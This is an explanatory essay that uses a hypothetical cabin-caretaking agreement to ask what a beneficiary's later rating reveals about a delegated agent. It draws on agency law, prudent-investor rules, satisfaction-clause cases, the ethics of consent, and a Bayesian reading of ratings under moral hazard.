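# Judging a delegated outcome after the beneficiary's preferences have changed

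## What is being judged when a beneficiary rates a delegated outcome?

In delegation, the principal hands over a task and sets its terms, the agent (a person or a system) carries it out, and the beneficiary is the person the task should serve. The principal and beneficiary are often the same person, as when a homeowner hires a builder, but they can be different people, as when a grandmother pays a tutor to teach her grandson. Later, perhaps years after the agreement, the beneficiary judges what the agent has delivered with a number, a review or a complaint. This rating is an obvious way to check on an agent, but it gets weaker the longer the job takes, because the beneficiary may no longer want what the agent agreed to provide.

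Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship (one that carries a duty of loyalty) in which the agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) shows that courts take each part of that definition seriously. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the US Supreme Court refused to treat the sponsors of a California ballot measure as agents of the state, because nobody controlled their arguments and they owed nobody a duty of loyalty. DeMott also contrasts agents, who extend the principal's reach and follow her instructions, with fiduciaries such as trustees, who stand in for a beneficiary and serve her best interests. Saying that a trustee did her beneficiary no good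 is therefore a serious charge, while an agent who did her principal no good may have done exactly what she was told.

### Mara's cabin

Suppose Mara gives Tom $10,000 to maintain her cabin for five years and keep it without electricity. When they make the agreement, she scores a plain cabin 8 out of 10 and a modernised one 3. Tom maintains the cabin and keeps it plain. Five years later, Mara scores a plain cabin 4 and a modernised one 9, so she rates Tom's work 4. This case is simpler than some because Mara is both principal and beneficiary, so she set the terms she now dislikes.

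Tom might instead have broken the agreement by wiring the cabin without asking, and Mara's preferences might not have changed. Combining these alternatives with what happened makes four cases, each with the score Mara would give.

| | Mara still prefers a plain cabin | Mara has come to prefer a modernised one |
|---|---|---|
| Tom keeps it plain | Agreement kept, Mara approves: 8 | Agreement kept, Mara disapproves: 4 |
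| Tom wires it | Agreement broken, Mara disapproves: 3 | Agreement broken, Mara approves: 9 |

In the left-hand column, the breach scores five points below the performance, as people would hope. In the right-hand column the order is reversed, and Tom would have earned his best mark by doing what he had promised not to do. The two low scores are only a point apart, even though Tom keeps his word in one case and breaks it in the other.

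Lawyers call some approvals of the kind in the bottom right-hand corner "ratification". The American Law Institute, in *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, defines ratification as affirming an earlier act so that it takes effect as if the agent had had authority for it. This definition presupposes that the agent lacked authority at the time of the act.

### Three questions behind one number

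A reader might take Mara's rating of 4 as a judgment of whether Tom honoured the agreement, whether she gained from what he did, or whether she is satisfied now.

Whether Tom honoured the agreement depends on whether he did what its terms required. Mara's present tastes are irrelevant unless the agreement made her satisfaction the test. Tom kept the cabin up and kept it plain. DeMott describes how a principal's consent, once given, continues to bind her to third-party transactions within its scope, even if she would by then prefer not to be bound. If Tom had authority to hire a roofer in Mara's name and did so, Mara owes the roofer his fee, even if she would now rather spend the money on cables. DeMott also distinguishes an agent's disloyalty from mere disappointment, so Mara can be thoroughly disappointed without Tom having wronged her.

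Whether Mara gained depends first on what Tom's work is compared with. She rates the result a 4, below the 9 she would give a modernised cabin, but she has never rated a cabin with five years of rain coming through the roof. If she would give that a 1, Tom's work left her three points better off by her current preferences, even though she is disappointed with it.

The answer also depends on what counts as a gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes three views of welfare. On the material view, a sound roof is a gain whatever Mara feels about it. On the wish-based view, a person gains when she gets what she wants, but Mara ranked the plain and modernised cabins in opposite orders at the two dates. The third view identifies welfare with a state of mind such as happiness, so an assessor would ask how Mara felt during her stays. All three views have problems.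 For example, people's wishes can be misinformed, and people can be happy in deprivation that nobody should accept.

The encyclopedia also notes that people want things for reasons other than their own good, which complicates any rating. If Mara asked for a plain cabin because she cared about dark skies over the valley, Tom could give her exactly what she wanted and earn a high score without making her life better.

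Finally, satisfaction can change over time. Contemporaneous satisfaction is how satisfied the beneficiary is while the agent is delivering the outcome or while she is living through it. Reflective satisfaction is how satisfied she is after time, fuller information and deliberation. Mara may have been content through four summers by lamplight and still give a 4 at the end. She may also give a 4 on the day she sees the cabin, then reconsider over the winter after going through Tom's accounts. A score given on the spot after five years need not match either kind of satisfaction.

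Reflective satisfaction resembles what the philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the encyclopedia, calls "ideally considered" preferences. These are the preferences a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. Arneson's standard is more demanding, and it is hypothetical. Mara can report how she feels after a winter's thought, but it is hard to work out what she would prefer under Arneson's conditions.

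### What can change between the agreement and the rating

Mara's scores may have changed because she learned a fact, her circumstances changed, she now wants different things for their own sake, or she is using the ten-point scale differently.

A little arithmetic shows how far the first of these can go. In the version of decision theory that descends from the statistician Leonard Savage, a person attaches a value to each possible consequence and a probability to each state of the world, and the worth of an option is the average of the values weighted by the probabilities. Suppose that Mara's scores are averages of this kind. She values a lit and quiet cabin at 10 and a lit and noisy one at 2, and at the signing she thinks the chance of noise, from a generator say, is 7/8. A modernised cabin then scores

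(7/8 × 2) + (1/8 × 10) = 3.

Later she hears how quiet modern equipment is and lowers the chance of noise to 1/8:

(1/8 × 2) + (7/8 × 10) = 9.

The plain cabin works the same way. Suppose she values it at 9 if oil lamps are safe and at 1 if they are a fire hazard. If she thinks the chance that they are safe is 7/8, the cabin scores 8. When she lowers that chance to 3/8, it scores 4. This accounts for all four of Mara's numbers, even though she wants the same things she wanted at the start, quiet and safety.

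The same sums are also consistent with a change in circumstances. If the woods were always dry and Mara has only now read the fire service's report, she has learned a fact that she could in principle have known when she wrote the terms. If a run of hot summers has dried out the woods since then, the lamps really are more dangerous than they were, and she could not have discovered this through research at the signing. A rough test for both cases is to ask what Mara would have said at the outset if she had been told the new facts. If she would have said "in that case, wire it", her deeper wants probably haven't changed.

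Mara's score can also change because she uses the scale differently. She may once have given an 8 to anything pleasant and now keep it for the remarkable, so her score for the cabin falls even though she likes it as much as before. (Psychologists count such changes of standard as one form of response shift.) A stricter standard applied to everything cannot explain all of Mara's scores, though, because it would lower the scores of both the plain and the modernised cabin without putting the modernised one ahead. But people who collect ratings usually ask for one number, and nobody could tell from a fall from 8 to 4 alone whether Mara's preferences or her standard had changed.

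The remaining case is preference change proper, a change in what a person wants for its own sake. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), give the fullest account of what makes such a change fundamental. They treat a preference as a mental state that compares two alternatives and, in the right conditions, causes a choice between them. Some preferences derive from others. For example, a person who learns that the left-hand lottery ticket is the winner comes to prefer it to the right-hand one, but only because she already preferred winning to losing. A preference is fundamental when no other preference, together with her beliefs, either grounds it (makes it the case that she has it) or justifies it. One can find a fundamental preference by asking why she prefers one thing to another until the answer is that she just likes it more. Fundamental preference change occurs when at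 least one fundamental preference alters, appears or disappears.

On this definition, finding that Mara learned something does not show that her fundamental wants stayed the same. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses all taste for company after a letter brings her news of a death. The letter gave her information, but it changed what she fundamentally wanted rather than giving her a reason, based on her other wants, to prefer staying at home. Mara could have changed in the opposite direction if a bereavement had left her unable to bear dark and silent evenings.

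Some preferences are of both kinds. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a citizen who values democracy for itself and also because she thinks it curbs corruption. Mara may likewise have liked plainness both for its own sake and because it was cheap. If so, a fall in the price of solar panels would remove only the second reason.

### Do fundamental wants change at all?

Not everyone accepts the distinction. Many economists treat talk of preferences as shorthand for patterns of choice, and on that reading Mara has no inner state that could be called fundamental. The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that any preference is independent of belief. He argues that people want wealth and good looks, but not where these would provoke others to kill them, and that even preferring chocolate to strawberry ice cream depends on what one believes. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that a chain of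 preferences, each justified by the next, must stop somewhere, go on for ever or run in a circle. A finite mind cannot store an endless chain, and a circle justifies nothing, so some preferences must be fundamental.

A more influential challenge accepts that people have fundamental preferences but denies that these change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that when people's tastes appear to change, their tastes are stable and they are responding to new prices, incomes and information. In their account, a heroin addict has always wanted a commodity called euphoria, which past use has made harder for him to produce. A follower of fashion has always wanted social distinction, which last year's jacket no longer supplies. It would be easy to explain Mara's case in the same way, by saying that she has always wanted a restful evening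 and that, at her age, having one without electric light takes more work than it used to.

Strohmaier and Messerli reply that one can nearly always build such a model, but that this does not make it true. Heroin acts on the brain, and if preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if the drug left them all unchanged. Growing up and pregnancy plausibly alter them too. They also cite the theorists Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who object that treating every change of taste as a change of information requires people to have beliefs and preferences about implausibly many things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also favors the view that preferences really change. It notes that economists largely dropped the subject after 1977, and argues, among other things, that self-restraint is hard to understand unless people's motivations can really change. The case for real change looks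 stronger, though Strohmaier and Messerli themselves warn that a theorist can easily invoke a change of preference to explain any puzzle.

Tom followed Mara's instructions and honoured the agreement on either view, but the dispute affects how to read her 4. If Stigler and Becker are right about Mara, her rating is a better-informed judgment that his work fell short of a goal she had from the start. If her fundamental preferences have changed, the rating measures his work against a goal she did not have when he took the job.

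### Value drift

Preferences can change without an event such as a letter or a bereavement. Value drift is gradual preference change that the person did not choose and may not notice. The Alignment Forum's *Value Drift*, a reference page on a site for AI safety research, applies the term to both people and AI systems and says that the change is often unintended. In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit observed that every choice changes the chooser a little and that these changes add up over a life. She distinguished them from what she called opting, in which a person believes both that they have a genuine choice and that it will irreversibly change the core of who they are. Someone who lacks either belief is converting or drifting.

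Long-running surveys suggest that broad values change in adulthood, slowly and unevenly. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (*Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, 2023) analysed 26 years of data from a representative German sample of 19,566 people and 18 years of data from a smaller group of peace activists. Values kept changing until about age 40, though more slowly than in youth. People came to care more about others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (*Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and found change mainly among Millennials, with some values, such as conformity, holding steady.

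Data over shorter spans are noisier. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, report from earlier studies that two measurements of people's values correlated at 0.75 on average when taken six weeks apart and at 0.56 when taken one to two years apart. Few people acquire new values in six weeks, so much of the gap between 0.75 and a perfect correlation must be measurement error. The lower correlation after one to two years is some evidence that values do change, though the two figures come from different studies. All of this work concerns abstract ideals such as security or achievement, and more specific preferences, such as a taste for lamplight, may well change faster.

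People do not reliably report how their preferences have changed. In the experiments in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected their basic values to change less in the future than they remembered them changing over the same length of time in the past. Chinese participants expected and remembered about the same amount of change. Neither group's expectations were checked against later changes, so the result shows that the British participants' outlook was lopsided, but not how wrong it was. But *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* notes that how people think their values have changed can differ substantially from how they actually changed. After five years, Mara may sincerely say that she had always wanted a light over the stove, and the 8 she gave a plain cabin at the signing may be the only evidence that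 she had not.

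## What does it take to keep the agreement, and when is that fixed?

Whether Mara's change of taste counts against Tom depends on what he promised her. He could have promised to follow a fixed instruction, which names something he must do or avoid, or to do whatever she wanted at the time of each decision. He could also have promised to take a certain standard of care while making the choices himself, or to produce a result that satisfied her. Her rating of 4 would count differently under each of these promises.

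| Kind of term | What Mara might have written | What decides the matter | What her 4 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | "Keep the cabin without electricity." | Whether Tom has wired it | Nothing |
| Wishes when the agent acts | "Run the place as I would want at the time." | What Tom could reasonably tell about her wishes at each decision | A hint that her wishes may have changed before he acted |
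| Standard of care | "Look after it as a competent caretaker would." | What Tom knew, checked and did at each decision | A reason to inspect his work |
| Satisfaction | "I will pay the last $2,000 if I am satisfied at the end." | Mara's verdict at the end, or a reasonable owner's | Possibly the whole answer |

Most agreements mix these kinds of obligation. Tom's contained a fixed instruction about electricity and a looser duty to maintain the cabin, which is most naturally read as a standard of care. He could have followed the instruction and still failed in the duty by letting the gutters rot.

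### Instructions and present wishes

In the law of agency, both the principal's instructions and her present wishes matter. This law covers Tom when he does things like hiring a roofer in Mara's name. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an agent must comply with all the principal's lawful instructions and stay within his authority. But he has authority only if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what she has communicated to him that she wants him to act that way. A neighbouring section, reproduced on the free legal textbook site Open Casebook, extends his authority to whatever is necessary or incidental to her objectives, as he reasonably understands them when he decides how to act. To test the limits of this authority, the casebook gives the example of an agent who is told to fix the brakes and opens a research laboratory for new braking technology. DeMott concludes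 more generally that an agent should interpret his instructions in light of the principal's present wishes.

Suppose Tom hires the roofer in year two, and Mara comes to prefer a modernised cabin in year four. His belief about her wishes was reasonable and true when he acted on it, and her later change of taste can't alter that. Now suppose her taste had already changed in year one, but she told nobody. Tom's belief in year two was then false but still reasonable, so he still had authority.

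Mara's change of taste would count against Tom only if he had reason to know of it, for example if she had written to ask where she could plug in a heater. Under the *Restatement*, an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead him to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. Such a letter might therefore end Tom's authority to spend Mara's money on a dozen new oil lamps. It would not authorise him to hire an electrician, because she has not told him that she wants one. It would be sensible to ring her and ask.

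A 4 at the end of year five doesn't show when Mara changed her mind or what Tom had heard.

### Care without hindsight

For standards of care, the clearest rule about timing comes from trusts, in which a trustee manages property for beneficiaries. Many American states have adopted the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model statute on how trustees should invest. Under section 8, which appears in the Colorado Revised Statutes as *Reviewing compliance* (1995), courts judge a trustee's compliance by the facts and circumstances at the time of the decision or action, not by hindsight. The official comment explains that trustees are not insurers, and that some sound decisions turn out badly. North Carolina's version, *Reviewing compliance* (2005), contains the same sentence. New Hampshire's version, *Reviewing Compliance*, adds that the test is the trustee's conduct, not the return, and that failing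 to match a financial index is no evidence of a breach.

A trustee cannot meet this standard just by meaning well. The drafters' comments, which the Maine Legislature printed in *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995), describe prudence as objective and comparative. A prudent trustee behaves as other trustees in a similar position would, with professionals measured against prudent professionals and amateurs against prudent amateurs. A trustee must also investigate. The comments cite *Estate of Collins*, a California case in which trustees lent money on a junior mortgage over undeveloped land without having the land appraised, and relied on unaudited financial statements. The court held them liable for the losses because of what they had failed to check before lending. They would have been just as careless if the borrower had repaid the loan in full.

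Suppose Tom chose cedar shingles in year one on a surveyor's advice, and they split in a freak frost in year five. If Mara rates him 4 because the roof leaks, she is reporting a real loss, but Tom may still have taken proper care. If he had hired the first roofer he met and been lucky, he might have earned an 8 despite being careless. The rule against hindsight protects trustees from outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out.

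Under the rule, a trustee's duties can still change after he takes the job. According to the Maine comments, managing a trust includes monitoring whether existing investments remain suitable. The Act also lists circumstances a trustee should consider where relevant, including the beneficiaries' other resources, their need for regular income and any special value an asset has for them. So if a trustee knows, when deciding whether to sell a family piano, that a beneficiary has grown attached to it, he should weigh her attachment along with the other relevant circumstances.

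Fixed instructions can also override the ordinary standard. Under the Act, the terms of a trust can expand, restrict or remove the prudent investor rule, and a trustee is not liable to the extent that he reasonably relied on those terms. If Mara complained that any competent caretaker would have installed electric heating to keep out the damp, Tom could similarly defend himself by pointing to her instruction.

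### Satisfaction as the test

A satisfaction clause gives a later verdict the most power, and courts have had to decide whose verdict counts. In *Gibson v. Cranage*, decided by the Michigan Supreme Court in 1878, a seller had persuaded a grieving father to order an enlarged portrait of his dead daughter, made from a small photograph. By the father's account, he did not have to take it or pay for it unless he was perfectly satisfied. He disliked the result and cancelled the order. The seller had the artist change the picture, but the father refused to look at it again until the trial, when he found the same faults. Justice Marston conceded that the picture might be excellent and that the father perhaps ought to have liked it, but ruled for him because the agreement gave nobody else the right to decide.

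A century later, a dispute over a factory wall ended differently. General Motors was extending a Chevrolet plant in Indiana, and its contractor, Baystone, hired Morin to put up aluminium siding that matched the existing walls. The contract left decisions about "artistic effect" and acceptability to the owner. The finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from an acute angle, and General Motors' representative rejected it. Baystone replaced the siding and refused to pay Morin the remaining $23,000. The trial judge told the jury to ask whether a reasonable owner should have been satisfied, and the jury found for Morin.

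Posner (1983), in *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc*, upheld the verdict, relying on section 228 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law. Under section 228, the preferred reading of a satisfaction clause is that the work must satisfy a reasonable person in the buyer's position, provided it is practicable to determine whether it would. Posner justified this as a guess at what the parties would have agreed if they had foreseen the dispute. A supplier who had to please one person's taste would charge more for the risk, and a company building a factory would be unlikely to pay extra for that. Someone ordering a portrait, however, wants it to please him rather than experts.

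Posner admitted that he was guessing how much the wall's looks had mattered to General Motors. There was evidence that the replacement siding, which General Motors accepted, had the same stripes. He also said that the parties could have given the company a right to reject the siding on taste alone, if they had made that intention clear.

Mara's 4 would count differently under the two standards. Suppose she has held back $2,000 until she is satisfied. Under reasonable satisfaction, an assessor should ask how a reasonable owner who had ordered a plain cabin would react to a sound, plain one. That owner would presumably be content, so Tom should get the money. Under honest satisfaction, Mara's sincere disappointment may be enough for her to keep it.

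Neither court faced a buyer who honestly disliked a feature she had specified. But Posner noted that even courts that require only honesty assume the contract made payment depend on the buyer's satisfaction with the particular aspect she is dissatisfied with. If Mara's clause covered only the quality of Tom's upkeep, her new wish for sockets is irrelevant, and someone needs to ask her to rate the upkeep alone. If it covered everything about the cabin, Tom took on the risk that her taste would change and, by Posner's reasoning about prices, should have charged for that risk.

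Even when Mara is entitled to keep the $2,000, Tom has not necessarily broken a promise. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, as excerpted in Open Casebook's *Breach*, separates conditions from duties. A condition is an uncertain event that must happen before a payment or other performance falls due. In one illustration, a shipowner promises to carry a cargo to Portsmouth, and the customer promises to pay on condition that the ship sails there directly. The ship delivers the cargo but calls at another port on the way. The customer owes nothing, but the shipowner has not broken a promise, because he never promised to sail directly. If he had, he would be in breach and the customer would still owe him nothing.

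Tom is in the shipowner's original position unless he promised that Mara would be satisfied. Marston read the portrait seller's agreement as such a promise and concluded that the seller had not performed it. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats such promises as unusual, since people do not normally promise an event that the other party controls.

There are also limits on what counts as an honest verdict. In several illustrations in Open Casebook, a builder's payment depends on the client's architect being satisfied. If the architect inspects the work and honestly dislikes it, the builder cannot claim payment, even if other experts disagree. If the architect skips a proper inspection or makes a gross mistake about the facts, the builder can claim payment provided the architect should reasonably have been satisfied. By analogy, a false belief that Tom sold her stove should not entitle Mara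 to withhold the money. The analogy is loose, though, because an architect judges on someone else's behalf, and because the father in the portrait case won even though he had declined to look at the altered picture.

### Ratification and release

Suppose now that Tom broke his promise by hiring an electrician in Mara's name, and that she was delighted and rated the result 9. If she ratifies the contract, she owes the electrician his fee.

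A principal normally ratifies an act because her agent lacked the authority for it. A cautious principal may also ratify because she is unsure whether he had authority, but that still depends on what she told him before he acted. So ratification changes who owes what to whom from then on, but it cannot show that Tom followed his instructions.

Release works differently, because it concerns claims against the agent. DeMott mentions agreements, made when the relationship ends, in which a principal gives up claims against her agent. For trusts, the Maine Legislature's comments record a traditional rule that beneficiaries can excuse a trustee's performance when all of them are capable and none is misinformed. An adult beneficiary who is pleased with the trustee therefore cannot excuse him on behalf of her younger brother.

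The law of agency has a comparable safeguard for consent to disloyal conduct, such as taking a secret commission. According to the American Law Institute, an agent who seeks this consent must act in good faith and deal fairly. He must also disclose every material fact that he knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, unless she already knows it or does not want to know it. Her consent must concern a specific act, or a type of act that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A 9 from Mara would fall well short of this standard if Tom had not told her that the electrician was paying him.

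These conditions make a release fairer to the person who signs it, but they do not make it a finding about the agent's conduct. A beneficiary's signature does not show whether she released the trustee because he did everything properly, because his breach caused her no loss, because a lawsuit would be expensive, or because he is her uncle.

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* distinguishes approval from performance with an example. A landlord promises to clear certain property from a building, and the tenant's duty to pay rent depends on its removal. After most of it is gone, the tenant says he will pay anyway. He now owes the rent, but the landlord still has a duty to remove the rest and is in breach if he does not. Similarly, if Mara pays Tom the last $2,000 despite the wiring, she gives up a reason for withholding money but does not change what he promised. Whether her approval could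 make his decision morally right is a separate question from whether he kept his word.

### When the beneficiary changes her mind first

The answer changes if Mara speaks before Tom acts. Suppose she rings in year three and says, "Wire it if you like." Tom owed it to her to keep the cabin plain, so she can free him from that duty, and wiring the cabin is then not a breach. If she says the same thing a week after he has wired it, she is forgiving a breach.

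*Fickle consent* (Dougherty, 2013) explains the structure behind this power. A person who makes a promise gives someone else a right and takes on a duty, while a person who consents waives a right and frees someone else from a duty. Because the promisee holds the right, the promisee can release the promisor, but the promisor cannot release himself. A friend who has promised to help with a house move is still bound after announcing that he takes the promise back. Tom also cannot free himself by predicting that Mara would let him off if he asked.

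Mara's release would remove Tom's duty to leave the cabin unwired, but it would not oblige him to install wiring for the same fee. The power to release someone from a promise belongs to the person who received the promise, who may not be the beneficiary. If a tutor has promised a grandmother to give her grandson weekly lessons, the boy's delight at a cancelled lesson does not release the tutor.

Withdrawing permission raises a harder problem than releasing someone from a promise. Suppose Mara agreed that Tom could replace her old front door, but she calls on the morning of the job and tells him to leave it alone. Tom has known her for years and is sure that by spring she will wish he had gone ahead. She consented in the past and he expects her to approve in the future, but she refuses now.

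Dougherty discusses such a case. Alfred has long wanted an earring and has made an appointment for a friend to pierce his ear, but on the day he loses his nerve and calls it off. The friend knows that Alfred always does this and will later say the piercing would have been fine. Dougherty thinks it is plain that the friend must not pierce his ear. In his view, outside binding contracts, a person's present refusal defeats their earlier consent if they are in a suitable state of mind. Other considerations can still outweigh the refusal. For example, someone fleeing a violent mob may cross a lawn even if its owner has told them to keep off.

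In the penultimate draft of *Fickle Consent*, Dougherty's principle was that present refusal defeats both past and future consent. In the published paper he does not assume that future consent exists, and in a footnote he invites those who believe in it to strengthen the principle accordingly.

It is surprisingly hard to say why the present should have this priority. Dougherty argues that autonomy does not settle the question, because Alfred's past decision was also his own, and people who keep their promises govern themselves by past decisions. If we instead treated Alfred's earlier and later selves as separate people who cannot consent for each other, his earlier self could not bind his later self by a promise either, and there would be no promises to keep.

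Dougherty explains the rule by arguing that it serves people better than its rivals. He says that making initial consent final would help Alfred get his earring, but would endanger someone who tells a lover to come into their home at any time and later finds that the lover has become an enemy. Dougherty concedes that this argument is not decisive, because people could learn to give only conditional consent, and under the present rule they can already bind themselves with promises and penalties.

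Dougherty puts more weight on mistakes by the person who needs the consent. That person can usually ask what the other wants now, but both may misremember what she agreed to last month, and a dishonest person can pretend to misremember. In his starkest example, sexual consent, making initial consent final would let a man defend himself by claiming to remember an unconditional yes. Dougherty also rejects combining past and present answers into an overall verdict, because nobody knows the formula for doing so. A rule based on future consent would do badly because future consent is hard to predict.

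This last argument is weakest in Alfred's case, where the friend knows what Alfred will say. Dougherty can reply that a good rule doesn't have to help every time someone follows it. That reply requires a wider moral theory on which useful rules bind people even in exceptional cases, and he says he has not defended one. The practical argument is strong enough for Tom, who is confident about what Mara will think by spring but is only guessing.

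A refusal must also be what Dougherty calls "well-formed". In Homer, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens, and they rightly ignore his pleas to be released if the song has driven him mad. The philosopher Andy Egan imagined subtler Sirens, whose song leaves listeners calm and rational but changes what they want. Dougherty thinks the sailors would then have to untie Odysseus. In a casual show of hands at a philosophy conference, the audience disagreed with him by 27 to 10, so philosophers who have thought about the case are divided over a calm refusal that comes from altered preferences.

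Tom has a contract, but the exception for contracts does not clearly cover him. Dougherty's main example is a lease, which a landlord often cannot cancel at will. The written terms make it clear what the landlord agreed to, the tenant relies heavily on having somewhere to live, and the landlord loses relatively little by keeping to the deal. Tom does not rely on access to Mara's front door as a tenant relies on a home. The law of agency also favours Mara. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, a principal can revoke an agent's authority whatever they agreed beforehand, with exceptions such as powers that secure a debt, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Tom should therefore leave the door alone, though he may still be entitled to payment, since, as DeMott points out, an agent can have contractual rights distinct from his duties as an agent.

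A refusal that comes after the work is finished does not have this effect. Dougherty imagines Jessica, who has recently taken up hipster fashion and asks for a trendy tattoo that she will one day regret. He thinks it is permissible to give her the tattoo, as long as she will enjoy it for long enough first. If Mara never rang, and said only in year five that she wished Tom had left the old door in place, she would be in the same position as Jessica after she comes to regret her tattoo.

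## How much does a later rating reveal about what the agent did?

Suppose Mara lives four hours from her cabin. She can tell whether Tom wired it by looking for a switch, but she can't as easily tell whether he cleared the gutters every autumn or only in the week before her visit. If nobody watched the work, her later rating may be some of the only evidence about it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often good work earns a high rating than bad work does.

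### Hidden action

Economists call this a principal-agent problem with hidden action. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analysed a simple version. An agent privately chooses an action, such as how hard to work. That action and a random event, such as the weather, produce a result worth some amount of money. The principal sees the result but not the action, so she can tie the agent's pay only to the result. She wants the pay schedule that leaves her best off, given that the agent will refuse the job if the schedule promises him too little and will work only as hard as it makes worthwhile for him.

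Holmstrom assumes that the agent dislikes both effort and risk. If the principal could watch him, she could penalise him for shirking and otherwise share the risk of bad luck with him in the best way. Because she can't, she has to tie his pay more closely to the result, which gives him a reason to work but also lowers his pay when he has bad luck. Holmstrom proves that this arrangement is strictly worse than the one they could have if she could watch him.

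He also works out how strongly pay should respond to each result. Write f(x, a) for the probability of result x when the agent takes action a, and f_a(x, a) for the rate at which that probability rises as he works a little harder. Pay should then depart from pure risk-sharing in line with the ratio

f_a(x, a) / f(x, a).

The agent earns a bonus when extra effort would have made the result much more likely (a high ratio) and takes a cut when it would have made the result less likely (a negative ratio). If the ratio is zero, the result carries no information about his effort. In Holmstrom's example, a natural disaster destroys a crop, and the farm workers should not be held responsible for the loss beyond their ordinary share of the risk.

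In this model, the principal cuts the agent's pay after a bad result because the threat of a cut is what made him work. Holmstrom warns in a footnote that the cut isn't quite a finding that the agent slacked. A principal who has set the pay schedule already knows what a rational agent will do under it, so she learns nothing about him from a bad result. Holmstrom nevertheless thinks that in practice people do treat a bad result as evidence of slacking. Unlike this principal, someone judging Tom after five years is unsure what he did.

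### When a signal is worth using

Suppose now that the principal can see a second signal, y, as well as the result x. For Mara, x might be the state of the roof and y a neighbour's account of how often Tom's van was outside. Holmstrom's informativeness principle identifies when the contract should use y. The second signal is worthless if the probability of seeing x and y together splits into two factors:

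f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a).

When the probability splits into a first factor that doesn't involve the action and a second that doesn't involve y, x alone reveals as much about the action as both signals together. Otherwise, y adds information about the action, and a contract that uses it can make both parties better off.

The condition is easier to see when the agent has only two options, keeping the agreement or breaking it. The likelihood ratio is then

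P(x, y | kept) / P(x, y | broken).

The principal should ignore y if, for each result x, this ratio is the same for every value of y. A signal is worth using when, given everything the principal already knows, it would be more likely after one action than after the other. The neighbour's account probably adds a good deal if Mara knows only the state of the roof, but it adds nothing if she has a complete film of Tom's five years at the cabin.

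Holmstrom showed that any informative signal has some value, however noisy, provided that it costs nothing to collect and use. He remarks that even the most casual supervision of an agent can benefit both sides. But the theorem doesn't show how large the benefit is, and it can be negligible. The original proof also relies on a mathematical shortcut. As Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb point out in *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, it replaces the agent's full choice among actions with a condition on small changes in effort.

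A fact can also help in judging the agent's conduct even if it isn't evidence about that conduct by itself. A flood isn't evidence about whether a farm worker was lazy, but an employer who knows about the flood will read a ruined harvest differently. In a similar example from Holmstrom, if the employer can tell which component of a machine failed, the repairman should earn more when that component was outside his control. Likewise, whether Mara's preferences have changed may reveal nothing about Tom by itself, but it affects what her rating of 4 reveals about him.

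### A hundred agreements

To see how large this effect can be, suppose agents keep 80 of 100 agreements and break the other 20. An assessor who knows only this should think there is a 0.8 probability that any one agent kept his agreement.

Suppose first that the beneficiaries' preferences are stable, and that they give a high rating to 80% of kept agreements and 20% of broken ones. The kept agreements then produce 64 high ratings and 16 low ones, and the broken ones produce 4 high and 16 low. Of the 68 high ratings, 64 follow a kept agreement, so a high rating raises the probability to

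64 / (64 + 4) = 0.94.

Half of the 32 low ratings follow a kept agreement, so even when nobody's preferences change, a low rating reduces the probability that the agent kept his agreement to 0.50. This is because broken agreements are four times as likely as kept ones to receive a low rating, but only a quarter as common.

Now suppose that half the beneficiaries change their preferences, and that those who change give high ratings half the time whatever the agent did. Kept agreements then earn a high rating 65% of the time (the average of 80% and 50%) and broken ones 35% of the time. A high rating now raises the probability that the agent kept the agreement to 0.88, and a low one reduces it only to 0.68, so the ratings still contain some information, but much less than before.

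Finally, suppose the half who change reverse the original rates, giving high ratings to 20% of kept agreements and 80% of broken ones. This is closer to Mara's case, since she would now rate the forbidden wiring above the cabin she ordered. Across everyone, kept and broken agreements each earn a high rating half the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the assessor should stay at 0.8 whatever the rating.

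| Beneficiaries | High ratings, agreement kept | High ratings, agreement broken | Probability kept after a high rating | Probability kept after a low rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stable | 80% | 20% | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Half change and rate at random | 65% | 35% | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Half change and reverse their rates | 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If three-quarters of the beneficiaries reversed their ratings, the ratings would become informative again, but in the opposite direction. The probability that the agent kept his agreement would be 0.88 after a low rating and 0.68 after a high one.

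The ratings look useless only because the assessor has mixed people whose preferences changed with people whose preferences stayed the same. The assessor can recover the lost information by finding out who changed. In the last row of the table, the probability that the agent kept the agreement rises to 0.94 after a low rating from someone whose preferences are known to have reversed, and falls to 0.50 after a low rating from someone whose preferences stayed the same.

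These calculations assume that preferences change equally often whether the agent keeps the agreement or breaks it. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, Mara came to like electric light because Tom installed wiring he wasn't supposed to.

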